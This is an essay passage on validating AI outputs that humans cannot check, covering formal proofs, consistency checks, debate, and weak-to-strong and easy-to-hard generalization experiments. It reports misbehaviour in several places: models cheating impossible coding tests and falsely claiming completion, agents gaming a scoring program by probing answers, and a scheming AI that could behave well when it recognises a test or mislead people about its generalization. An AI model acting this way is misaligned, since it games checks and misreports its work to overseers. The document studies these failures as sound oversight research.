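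Lean's checker would have rejected a proof that relied on such a sign error. Without a formal proof, the manuscripts need human readers, who are in short supply. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The article also reports that ChatGPT, when consulted, called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". As in Weyuker's comparison of two programs, one of the two models must be wrong about that proof, but we can't tell which from their disagreement alone.

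Later reports leave most of the unformalized results unsettled. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof. The article still gives the formalized share as about 42 percent, so either OpenAI had formalized little more by then or the figure was old. The unformalized manuscripts are untestable only in practice, because someone could still formalize them or spend the months it takes to read them.

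A formal proof can also leave a gap between the theorem and the claim. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and attached a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but nobody has checked the written proof that people would learn from.

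Lean verifies answers, not the system that produced them. A theorem is just as true if the model proves it on only one attempt in a hundred, so to learn how good the model is, we also need to know its failures. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Sutherland wants it to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. A developer could fix a list of open problems beforehand, have a person approve each formal statement and count the proofs that Lean accepted. This would give a success rate on open problems without an answer key, so the second premise of the validation circle is false for this kind of work.

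### Outcomes that arrive later

Later events or experiments may reveal the answer to a question about the world. An election forecast can be checked against the result, and a claim that a compound kills a certain bacterium can be tested in a laboratory. The people who record the outcome need not be able to predict it. A developer who stores a model's answers in advance can therefore measure its accuracy on questions that no one could answer at the time, as in the sealed envelope case.

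Waiting to see whether an answer was right can take too long. A developer who wants to know how well a model forecasts events in 2035 will probably have replaced it many times by then. Sometimes a decision based on the model's answer also prevents the outcome that would have tested it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a system that advises judges on whether a suspect will commit another crime. If the suspect is jailed on its advice, nobody finds out whether he would have committed another crime if released. Forecasts can also change the events they are about. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, the bank may fail because customers read the forecast and withdraw their money.

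An outcome also measures a long piece of work only as a whole. When a chess program wins a forty-move game, the result doesn't show which moves were mistakes. A program can win almost all its games and still have a weakness that a beginner could exploit, as happened in Go. Fluri and colleagues recount how researchers defeated strong Go programs with simple strategies designed against them. Some trained an opponent by having it play repeatedly against the target program. Others searched for positions that looked equivalent to an examiner but that the program treated differently.

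The programs' earlier victories were real evidence of their average strength against opponents who were trying to play good Go. An opponent looking for a particular blunder chooses positions that hardly ever come up in such games. If a position comes up once in a million games, ten thousand games probably won't include it, but someone who knows how to reach it can do so every time. An AI could likewise do well on average on the questions physicists happen to ask and still have this kind of weakness.

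### Catching contradictions

The search for equivalent boards is a consistency test. Fluri and colleagues describe the general form. If several questions stand in some relation P, then their true answers must stand in some relation Q. People need to be able to recognise P and Q, but they don't need to know the answers. For instance, the probability that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and the probability that they won't must add up to one. If a model gives 70 percent for both, we can tell before 2035 that at least one of its forecasts is wrong.

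We can even calculate a minimum error rate. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions in pairs, each pair asking the same thing in opposite ways, and contradicts itself on 10 percent of the pairs. One answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 5 percent of all its answers are wrong. We can't calculate a corresponding maximum this way, because a model that got every question wrong would never contradict itself.

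Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. In one game between masters, Leela rated Black's winning chances at 68 percent and recommended a rook move. After Black played it, Leela rated those chances at zero.

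More computation reduced these failures only slowly. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before giving a rating, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered positions and kept those with the largest discrepancies found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling.

The forecasters in the same study, the now-old models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, were much less consistent. Fluri and colleagues asked each model for the probability of an event and of its opposite, which should add up to 1. The sum was off by more than 0.2 on 52.6 percent of questions for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9 percent for GPT-4. A more complex test used Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). On that test, the share of serious violations fell only from 68.6 percent with GPT-3.5-turbo to 58.8 percent with GPT-4.

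A follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), treats the forecasts as prices and measures the profit they would guarantee a bettor. A forecaster fails if that profit is at least one cent in a market with a one-dollar subsidy. A forecaster that gives an event 60 percent and its opposite 50 percent barely fails. Forecasts of 10 percent for the event and 100 percent for its opposite also add up to 110 percent, but they guarantee the bettor about ten times as much, because a forecaster in this market loses heavily for unjustified certainty.

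Answers can be consistent and still be useless or wrong. A forecaster that gives every event a probability of 50 percent passes the tests for opposites, for rephrased questions and for Bayes' rule. Physicists in 1880 could have given consistent answers about the aether, which does not exist. The approval rule would also pass most consistency tests, because experts remove many of the contradictions from their shared beliefs, but those beliefs can still be wrong.

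Developers may also be tempted to train a model to pass the consistency checks. Fluri and colleagues tried a simple version of this by instructing GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. Serious violations of the rule for opposites fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but violations on rephrased questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent, and results for Bayes' rule did not improve. This is only one experiment, and it used prompts instead of training, but it suggests that consistency on the rules a developer has trained for is weak evidence of consistency elsewhere.

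### Experts who can only rule things out

Sometimes people know only a little about the answer, but many people's partial knowledge can be combined to measure a system's performance. For example, a cardiologist may be certain that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* uses such judgements to estimate a system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

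Suppose each question has K options and each option has its own expert. For each question, the tester picks an expert at random and asks whether that expert's option is correct. If the expert says yes, the tester records the option as the correct answer. If the expert says no, the tester records it as ruled out and checks whether the system chose it.

A system that answers correctly never chooses an option that is truly wrong. When it answers incorrectly, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and there is one chance in K − 1 that this is the one the expert ruled out. So if the system's accuracy is A, the share of questions on which it chooses the ruled-out option is (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1). Writing q for the share on which it avoids that option, we get

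A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

With four options and q = 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, and nobody has to confirm any right answers to calculate it.

The estimate needs 1 + (K − 2) ÷ A times as many labels as ordinary marking, where K is the number of options per question and A is the system's accuracy. For a system that is 70 percent accurate on questions with four options, the factor is about 3.9. With sixteen options and 20 percent accuracy, it is 71, so the method is least efficient on the questions where systems are least accurate.

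In the paper's tests, the estimate was right on average but sometimes varied widely. On questions from a medical licensing exam, using 300 ruled-out options per run, the method estimated GPT-5-nano's accuracy at 92.67 percent on average over three runs, compared with 92.66 percent using the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, the estimate averaged 77.00 percent, compared with 77.97 percent, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 12.49 percentage points. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with sixteen possible industries, the method gave 10.75 percent, compared with 19.35 percent using ordinary labels.

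The researchers generated the "expert" judgements in these tests from the known answers instead of asking real experts. The results therefore confirm the algebra and show how noisy the estimates are, but they don't show how reliably a real cardiologist or financial analyst would rule out wrong options. Experts' mistakes would matter because the formula multiplies them by K − 1. If experts wrongly rejected their own option on one in ten of the questions where it was right, a system with a true accuracy of 95 percent on four-option questions would appear to score about 86 percent.

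The opposite mistake, scoring a system too high, is more worrying. A system that always picks an option the relevant expert would accept never picks one that expert has ruled out, so the formula gives it 100 percent, even on questions where the experts are wrong. The method extends what people can measure when each of them knows part of the truth, but it can't distinguish the truth rule from the approval rule if the experts share a mistaken picture. It also needs a list of options. The paper suggests turning some open-ended tasks into such a list, for example by asking the engineers for each part of a product whether a bug comes from their part. The method's developers accept that this won't work for every open-ended problem.

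### What a weak judge can learn from a strong prover

A woman who cannot tell red from green can test a friend's claim that two balls that look identical to her are different colours. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them to him again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers in a row would therefore give her strong evidence that the colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference.

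Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. Around 1990 they showed that such proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited running time. One of these problems is proving that no setting of the 300 switches satisfies their list of constraints.

The method replaces the constraints with a polynomial that equals 1 for a setting that works and 0 for one that doesn't. The prover then claims that the polynomial's sum over all settings is zero. The prover sends the judge a short polynomial in the first switch alone, which is supposed to be the sum over all settings of the other 299. The judge checks that this short polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, replaces the first switch with a random number from a very large range, and asks the prover to justify the short polynomial's value at that number.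 This leaves a similar claim about the remaining 299 switches.

If the original claim is false, the prover must send a wrong polynomial to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the random number almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. After 300 rounds no switches remain, and the judge can calculate the last value directly and see that it is wrong. Interactive proofs show that a weak judge can still check an answer, but an honest prover may have to do an impossible amount of computation, and the method doesn't provide a prover that can do it.

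Debate applies a related idea to two competing AI systems. Suppose they disagree about the output of a program that runs for a million steps. The judge asks each for the state of the computer halfway through. If they disagree about that state, the mistake lies in the first half; if they agree, it lies in the second. After about twenty halvings, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can carry out by hand to find out who was right.

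Debate works only if the judge is right about the final step, the honest debater can find the flaw, and the claim depends on steps that someone can decide one at a time. Questions in physics rarely divide up that neatly. An argument that rests on forty plausible but uncertain approximations may have no decisive step. A dishonest debater might also produce an argument whose flaw neither side can find, and then the honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

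Bowkis and colleagues object that current protocols assume one human can judge each part clearly and correctly. When researchers divide up their own work, some parts remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to the honesty of the next. Combining many uncertain and related judgements is also difficult. They still think division helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but as of May 2026 they consider it an open question how far this holds for alignment research. Debate experiments that hide a known answer from the judge can measure how often the better-informed side wins, but only on questions that someone has already answered.

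### Work with no clear standard

Weyuker's other kind of non-testable program has no oracle, and some of the work people want from AI comes close to this. Bowkis and colleagues call such work *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, meaning fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. One of their main examples is deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of a new model. There is no theorem for Lean to check, experts may be unable to list the possible conclusions, and waiting to see the outcome could mean releasing a dangerous system.

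Current models already misreport their work when the task has a clear standard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples. The developers could catch this without a correct solution because they knew none existed, so any claim of success was false. No one knows how to write an equivalent test for a question like "What do these forty experiments show?", where a misleading answer may be the one a reviewer finds most convincing.

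Reviewers may also not think to look for some mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI working as a researcher that designs a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test could then read the filename and behave well. Anyone who notices the filename can easily change it, but human researchers are unlikely to make that mistake, so a reviewer may never check for it.

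Physicists abandoned the aether theory because later experiments exposed the error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify, and that alignment research can't safely depend on it. Their argument is strongest for mistakes that become visible only after a dangerous system is released. Many smaller mistakes in alignment research will show up in ordinary experiments, as they do in other fields.

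All these checks rely on the assumption that an answer that passes is also right about the question people wanted to ask. For a matrix product, this assumption is a theorem, apart from a known and tiny chance of error. For a formal proof, people can test it by comparing the formal statement with the original question. For consistency, expert exclusions and debate, researchers can measure how well passing predicts accuracy on questions whose answers they have or will get later. On fuzzy tasks where no such answer ever becomes available, they can't test the assumption directly and would have to assume that the relation they measured elsewhere still holds.

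## Experiments that imitate the gap between people and stronger systems

Researchers can imitate problems that people cannot check by using problems with known answers and hiding the answers from whoever supervises the AI system. The supervisor may be a person without the relevant training or a much smaller model. The researchers then score the result against the known answers. The supervision method has to work without the answers, as it would in real use, but the researchers can still find out whether it worked.

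These experiments avoid the validation circle by dropping its first premise. They test a method on problems that are hard for the supervisor but not for the researchers, so relying on it for problems that are hard for everyone requires some reason to think the result carries over.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind that became known as *sandwiching*, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues took it up in 2022. The AI system knows more about a subject than one group of people and less than another. For medical questions, the two groups might be office workers and doctors. The office workers try to get correct answers out of the system, using whatever AI assistance the supervision method being tested allows but no help from doctors. Then the doctors mark the answers. If the office workers come close to the doctors' standard, the method has let people supervise a system that knows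 more than they do. Sandwiching needs subjects in which some people still know more than the system, and there will be fewer of these as systems improve.

### Small models in the place of people

Burns and colleagues compare their weak-to-strong experiments to sandwiching, but they used a small model instead of the non-experts and an answer key instead of the experts. They first trained the small model on true labels, then trained the strong model on labels the small one produced. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

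The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. In chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, the share recovered was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40 percent when the supervisor was nearly as strong as the student. In reward modelling, which means predicting which of several ChatGPT replies people preferred, the students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. This is concerning because developers use reward models to train chatbots.

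The students fell short partly because they copied their supervisor. A student that always gave the true answer would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. The students agreed more often than that, so they must have learned some of its mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore changed the training to reward the student for keeping to its own confident predictions even when the labels contradicted them. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80. The change made results slightly worse when the student was not much stronger than the supervisor, and it could also hurt them on tasks where larger models do worse even with true labels.

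Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size worked in chess, gave small improvements on language tasks and did nothing for reward modelling. Whether such chains can reach problems beyond human checking is a separate question. Training the student first on the ChatGPT conversations, without their ratings, did help with reward modelling. No single method worked everywhere, and the team knew which to use for each task only because it had the correct answers. Someone with a task too hard for people to check would have to choose a method without them.

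Burns and colleagues were aware of this. They compared their methods with the true answers during development, but set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. They also found that students began to overfit to the supervisor's mistakes before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment improved performance significantly, but the researchers needed true labels to find that moment, and they call this cheating.

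### From easier problems to harder ones

A developer could also avoid unreliable labels by training only on problems that people label well. In the experiments below, "hard" problems come from a difficult level of a benchmark with known answers, so every answer can be checked.

The most optimistic results come from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They trained models on easy questions, tested them on hard ones, and compared them with models trained on hard questions and with models that had received no training for the task. Their measure is the *supervision gap recovered*, or SGR:

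SGR = (easy − untrained) ÷ (hard − untrained).

All three terms are scores on hard test questions, and "easy" and "hard" refer to the training questions. The result was usually between 70 and 100 percent across four sets of questions, which ranged from third-grade science to college physics and computer science. Hase and colleagues sorted the questions by seven measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. In grade-school math, for example, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones took six to eleven. They also found that easy questions can be better training data when hard ones cost more to collect or are mislabeled more often. They suggest that training on easy questions draws out knowledge the model already has, regardless of how hard the question is.

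A high SGR does not mean the model answers hard questions well. Suppose an untrained model gets 50 percent of the hard questions right, training on hard questions raises that to 54 percent, and training on easy ones raises it to 53 percent. The SGR is then 75 percent, but the model trained on easy questions gained only three points and still gets 47 percent of the hard questions wrong. A developer learns only that training with labels for the hard questions would have added little.

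Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained a grader, hoping that the ability to judge solutions would generalize to harder problems better than the ability to produce them. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. The grader learned from solutions to the easy problems to judge whether each step was correct. It then scored another model's attempts at the hard problems without access to human labels for them.

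When a 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem and the grader weighted their votes, accuracy was 52.5 percent. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, with the grader's scores as the reward, reached 34.0 percent. The best earlier model of its kind, which was trained using human answers at every level, reached 33.0 percent. These were small models from 2023, and current systems do far better on MATH.

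Both figures cover all five levels. On levels 4 and 5 alone, reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's accuracy only from 14.9 to 16.0 percent, compared with a rise from 44.1 to 53.8 percent on the easy levels. The test had about 262 hard problems, judging from the reported percentages, so the model went from 39 correct answers to 42. With a different set of training solutions, accuracy on the hard problems rose from 12.2 to 14.9 percent, or by about seven problems. The evidence for the grader is better when it chooses among many solutions. Sun and colleagues report that its advantage over a majority vote was larger on the harder levels. In programming, a grader trained on introductory exercises picked the best of a model's sixteen attempts at interview-level problems, which raised the share solved completely from 6.0 to 10.7 percent.

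The hard answers were also not completely hidden, because Sun and colleagues decided when to stop the reinforcement learning by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems drawn from all five levels. This may have had only a small effect on the result, but the gain was also small, at three problems.

The most direct challenge to both studies is Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. Kordi and colleagues ignored human opinions of difficulty and measured how hard each question is for language models. They collected the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard and applied item response theory, which examiners use to design standardised tests. The version they chose gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes

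P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is about 88 percent. The fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the right and wrong answers together.

Kordi and colleagues then sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring groups. The benefit shrank as the distance grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than it had without training. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, a model trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the range upwards. Hase and colleagues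 had also noticed that performance may start to decline when the gap is large enough, but they used only two or three levels of difficulty, so they could not see much of the decline.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies may have overestimated the transfer. But the three studies differ in much more than the number of levels:

| Study | Models | Who finds the problem hard | Training | Compared with |
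|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mainly Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Mostly people; one measure uses models | A few examples in the prompt, a simple classifier, or light fine-tuning | No training, and training on hard questions |
| Sun and colleagues | Llemma, 7 and 34 billion | People | A grader that ranks or rewards solutions | Majority vote, and training on all levels |
| Kordi and colleagues | Seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, 1 to 14 billion | Thousands of language models | Full fine-tuning on one group | No training |

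Kordi and colleagues trained no graders, so their results don't count against the claim that judging generalizes further than solving. They also started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, and on the science benchmark ARC, training changed almost nothing in any group. If training on a question's own level would also have gained nothing, there was no benefit to transfer. Another benchmark has only 756 questions, or about 76 per group, and five rounds of full fine-tuning on so few could damage a model for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The decline with distance is still credible, because it appeared in models of different sizes from both families, and MMLU-Pro had about 1,200 questions per group.

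The difference in how the studies measure difficulty matters more. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty have little relation to difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation with model difficulty of 0.49 in grade-school math but −0.08 in MATH. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. School grade also had little relation to model difficulty. Some of the questions that Hase and colleagues counted as hard were therefore probably not hard for the model.

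This partly helps with the validation circle. If human and machine difficulty are largely unrelated, many of the problems that people cannot check may be easy for a model, though nobody would know which ones. The black hole question is probably hard for both people and models, and the decline that Kordi and colleagues measured is more relevant to such questions.

### The same problem in another form

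Moving from exams to research also changes how problems are posed. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) studied this change on its own by writing the same planning problems in ordinary English, as graphs and as code. In one of the English problems, a person has to fetch a lawnmower (5 minutes), check its fuel (5 minutes) and its parts (15 minutes), start it (5 minutes) and mow the lawn (60 minutes). The two checks can happen at the same time, so the job takes at least 85 minutes.

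Models trained only on graphs or code became good at the form they were trained on, but the skill did not reliably carry over to English. After training on graphs, one model tended to add up all the times in the English problems, which would give 90 minutes for the lawn. Lin and colleagues then trained models on simpler plans and tested them on more complicated ones in the same form. Three of the four training methods improved performance on the complicated plans. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of transfer are independent, and that transfer to a new form is harder for current models.

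Bowkis and colleagues expect continued training on data from actual use to help a model move from examiners' questions to working physicists' questions, and results from Lin and colleagues partly support this. A small model trained first on graphs and then on English got 78.2 percent of the English problems right, compared with 69.8 percent after the same amount of training on English alone. But the second stage rewarded correct answers in English. If nobody can check any of the problems that come in the new form, a developer cannot supply that reward, and the change of form becomes as troublesome as the change in difficulty.

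### Methods that use no labels

*Unsupervised elicitation* tries to find, without labels, what a model already treats as true. One of its methods, contrast-consistent search, presents a claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. It then looks for a direction in these numbers along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. Truth should produce this pattern, but so should any other property that only one version has.

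In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised elicitation and easy-to-hard methods under conditions developers can expect in real use. They argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy because truth tends to be the most obvious difference between the statements, right and wrong examples are equally common, and the model can answer every question. They built datasets that lack each of these advantages and tried the methods on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

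In the first challenge, the data contained a feature more prominent than truth. Canavan and colleagues took pairs of solutions to math problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2, perhaps because the model represents these features less prominently than agreement. In another test, the methods had to classify comments by politicians and others as true or false. Nearly all of them produced labels that matched the comments' political leaning better than their accuracy, even though the prompt was about accuracy. As with the approval rule, selecting labels only for consistency does not favor the true ones.

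The second challenge was a training set that contains mostly one kind of example. A developer who wants to detect malicious code, for instance, will have many harmless programs and few malicious ones. On math solutions, contrast-consistent search did much worse when all of the training solutions were correct, as expected, but surprisingly did no worse when all of them were wrong. The other test used sequences of computer commands. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing would give 0.5. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, only one method scored above 0.75. This was an easy-to-hard method trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

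In the third challenge, some of the questions had no answer the model could know. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political value judgements. A good method would be confident about the math and uncertain about the politics. Some methods ranked right solutions above wrong ones more than 80 percent of the time, but all of them were about as confident about politics as about math. This may be the most damaging failure for someone with hard problems, because a reliable "I can't tell" would show them which answers not to trust.

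Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first combined 128 or 256 directions in the activations, in the hope that at least some of them track truth. They reversed a new direction's scores before adding it to the ensemble unless it agreed with the others on most examples. The second remedy added labelled easy examples to the unsupervised search to rule out irrelevant features. They also combined the two remedies by giving more weight to directions that did well on the easy examples. Some ensembles followed accuracy instead of political leaning where every other method failed. But neither remedy worked reliably across the challenges, and the overconfidence about politics remained.

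Even these results slightly overstate how well the unsupervised methods work. Contrast-consistent search finds a direction but doesn't identify which end means "true". Canavan and colleagues followed earlier work in choosing the end that scored better, which requires true labels. On the other hand, they tested no methods that fine-tune the model and no weak-to-strong methods, and they acknowledge that mixing school math with political opinions isn't very realistic. They mainly warn that if a developer uses such a method to detect misconduct that people would not notice, the developer won't find out that it has stopped tracking the truth until something goes badly wrong.

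### When AI agents search for the method

In April 2026, Anthropic reported what looks like the largest success so far. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion, and the task was to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

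The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They did better when each started from a different research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few ideas. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to decide which of the supervisor's labels to trust, then adjusted the student until its preference stayed the same when the two replies were swapped. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, treated each label as unreliable evidence. It estimated the probability that the label was wrong, partly from how confidently the strong model disagreed, and used Bayes' rule to calculate a corrected label.

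Wen and colleagues tested two of the ideas on new datasets, allowing the agents to adjust settings but not the methods themselves. The best idea worked on both math and code. The second worked on math but failed on code, because it relies on judgements the strong model makes before any training, and these were much weaker on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried the witness method in Anthropic's own training system, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student and data on which replies people find helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They explain that the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, since they asked only for a single-token choice between A and B and never let the model reason first. If they are right, the method itself may be sound. But they add that the agents' ideas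 tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with, and that an idea transfers only if those features are present in the new setting.

The agents also gamed the measure. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring program that returned the PGR. Agents worked out the correct answers to the questions they were least sure about by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score went up. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. In math, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. In coding, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more often right. Wen and colleagues had foreseen none of this. Limiting the number of submissions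 helped only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

Harder test questions did not expose the shortcuts, because the same patterns held there. Wen and colleagues used the chat task for the main search because it was less vulnerable to them, but they admit that unlimited scoring had in effect made the test set part of the development process. The 0.97 is the best result from a great many attempts at a known target. The successful transfer to math and code is therefore stronger evidence, although it involved only one idea and two small models.

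One of the tricks shows a weakness in this kind of experiment. On the coding task, some agents wrote tests and ran the solutions to see which ones worked, without using either the supervisor or the student. This counted as cheating only because the experiment pretended that nobody could check the code. A sufficiently capable researcher will find a way to check solutions that can be checked, so the pretence becomes harder to keep up as the agents become more capable. A method that secretly relies on such checks will be useless when checking is impossible.

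### How far the imitation resembles the real thing

These experiments are better at refuting a method than at supporting one. If a method labels comments by their political leaning when the prompt asks about accuracy, nobody should trust it to find the truth about black holes. But even a refutation may apply only to models of a certain size. Training on number comparisons would have looked useless for detecting malicious commands if Canavan and colleagues had tried only the smaller model. Wen and colleagues also expect that some of the directions that failed on their small models would work on more capable ones.

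How strongly these experiments support a method depends on how closely the imitated gap resembles the real one. Burns and colleagues name two differences that could each make their results too optimistic.

First, a future model may find its supervisor's mistakes much easier to imitate. Small models are a poor substitute for human supervisors here because GPT-4 was trained to predict human writing but not GPT-2's errors. Larger students in fact agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did. A model that learns from human text will get very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes, so it could more easily become the human simulator from the diamond example.

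The second difference is that the strong models may have been trained on human answers to the test questions. GPT-4's training text probably includes simple science questions much like those in the benchmarks. The weak supervisor then only has to elicit something that was in the student's training text. No text contains the settled answer to the black hole question, so a model would have to derive it, and an answer the model has derived may be harder to elicit.

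Burns and colleagues tested the second difference with images. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for much stronger models trained on unlabelled images. These models could not have seen the answers in training, yet they recovered about 40 to 60 percent of the gap. So weak-to-strong generalization doesn't depend entirely on answers in the training data. But the test used categories that people recognise at a glance, and a model might represent these far more clearly than facts about quantum gravity.

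The chatbot tasks differ in another way, because their answer keys record which replies people preferred. This is true of reward modelling and of the chat data on which Wen and colleagues trained their models. A student with a PGR of 1 on such a task has fully learned to predict human approval. That is useful for many purposes, but the score cannot show whether the student would give the true answer when people prefer a false one, because the key would mark the true answer wrong.

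The bridging assumption is that the imitated gap resembles the real one in whatever respects make the method succeed or fail. Parts of this can be tested. Researchers could train a strong model to predict its weak supervisor's mistakes before the experiment starts, and measure how much the PGR falls. They could remove a subject from the training text and see whether weak labels still draw out knowledge of it, although training a large model again would be expensive. They can also check whether success across one gap predicts success across another, and the failure of the witness method in Anthropic's production system is an early warning that it may not. (Theorems about weak-to-strong learning try to state the conditions under which it should.)

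The most direct test would use people as the weak supervisors and check the model's answers against later results. Physicists could label a few hundred open questions with their best guesses, and a developer could train a model on those labels and store its answers. As experiments settle some of the questions, the developer would learn whether the model had done better than the physicists. The test would cover only questions that people settle within a few years. The developer would have to assume that the model does equally well on questions that nobody ever settles, though those may stay open because they are harder.

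## Extending the tested range step by step, and tests that cannot safely be run

A developer can also use problems people can check to estimate how a model would do on harder ones. Carlsmith gives an example where people can evaluate physics problems of difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. The developer trains a model on level 1, tests it on level 2 without training on it, and uses the result as evidence of how well the model would do on level 3. Unlike the weak-to-strong experiments, which used a small model in place of human supervisors, this method lets the developer test the model it wants to use, in the subject it wants to use it for.

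The score on level 2 is direct evidence only about the step from level 1 to level 2. It bears on the step from 2 to 3 only if the two steps are alike. Kordi and colleagues found that the benefit of training shrinks as test questions get further from the training questions, so one good result doesn't justify a large step. Carlsmith adds that the method fails for an AI that deliberately misleads people about how it will generalize, because such an AI could do well on level 2 and behave quite differently on level 3.

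### How thermometers got past mercury

Physicists once had the same difficulty with temperature. An ordinary mercury thermometer is useless below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, and above about 357 °C, where it boils. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how people extended the temperature scale. NYU lecture notes on the book's third chapter, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, collect the measurements.

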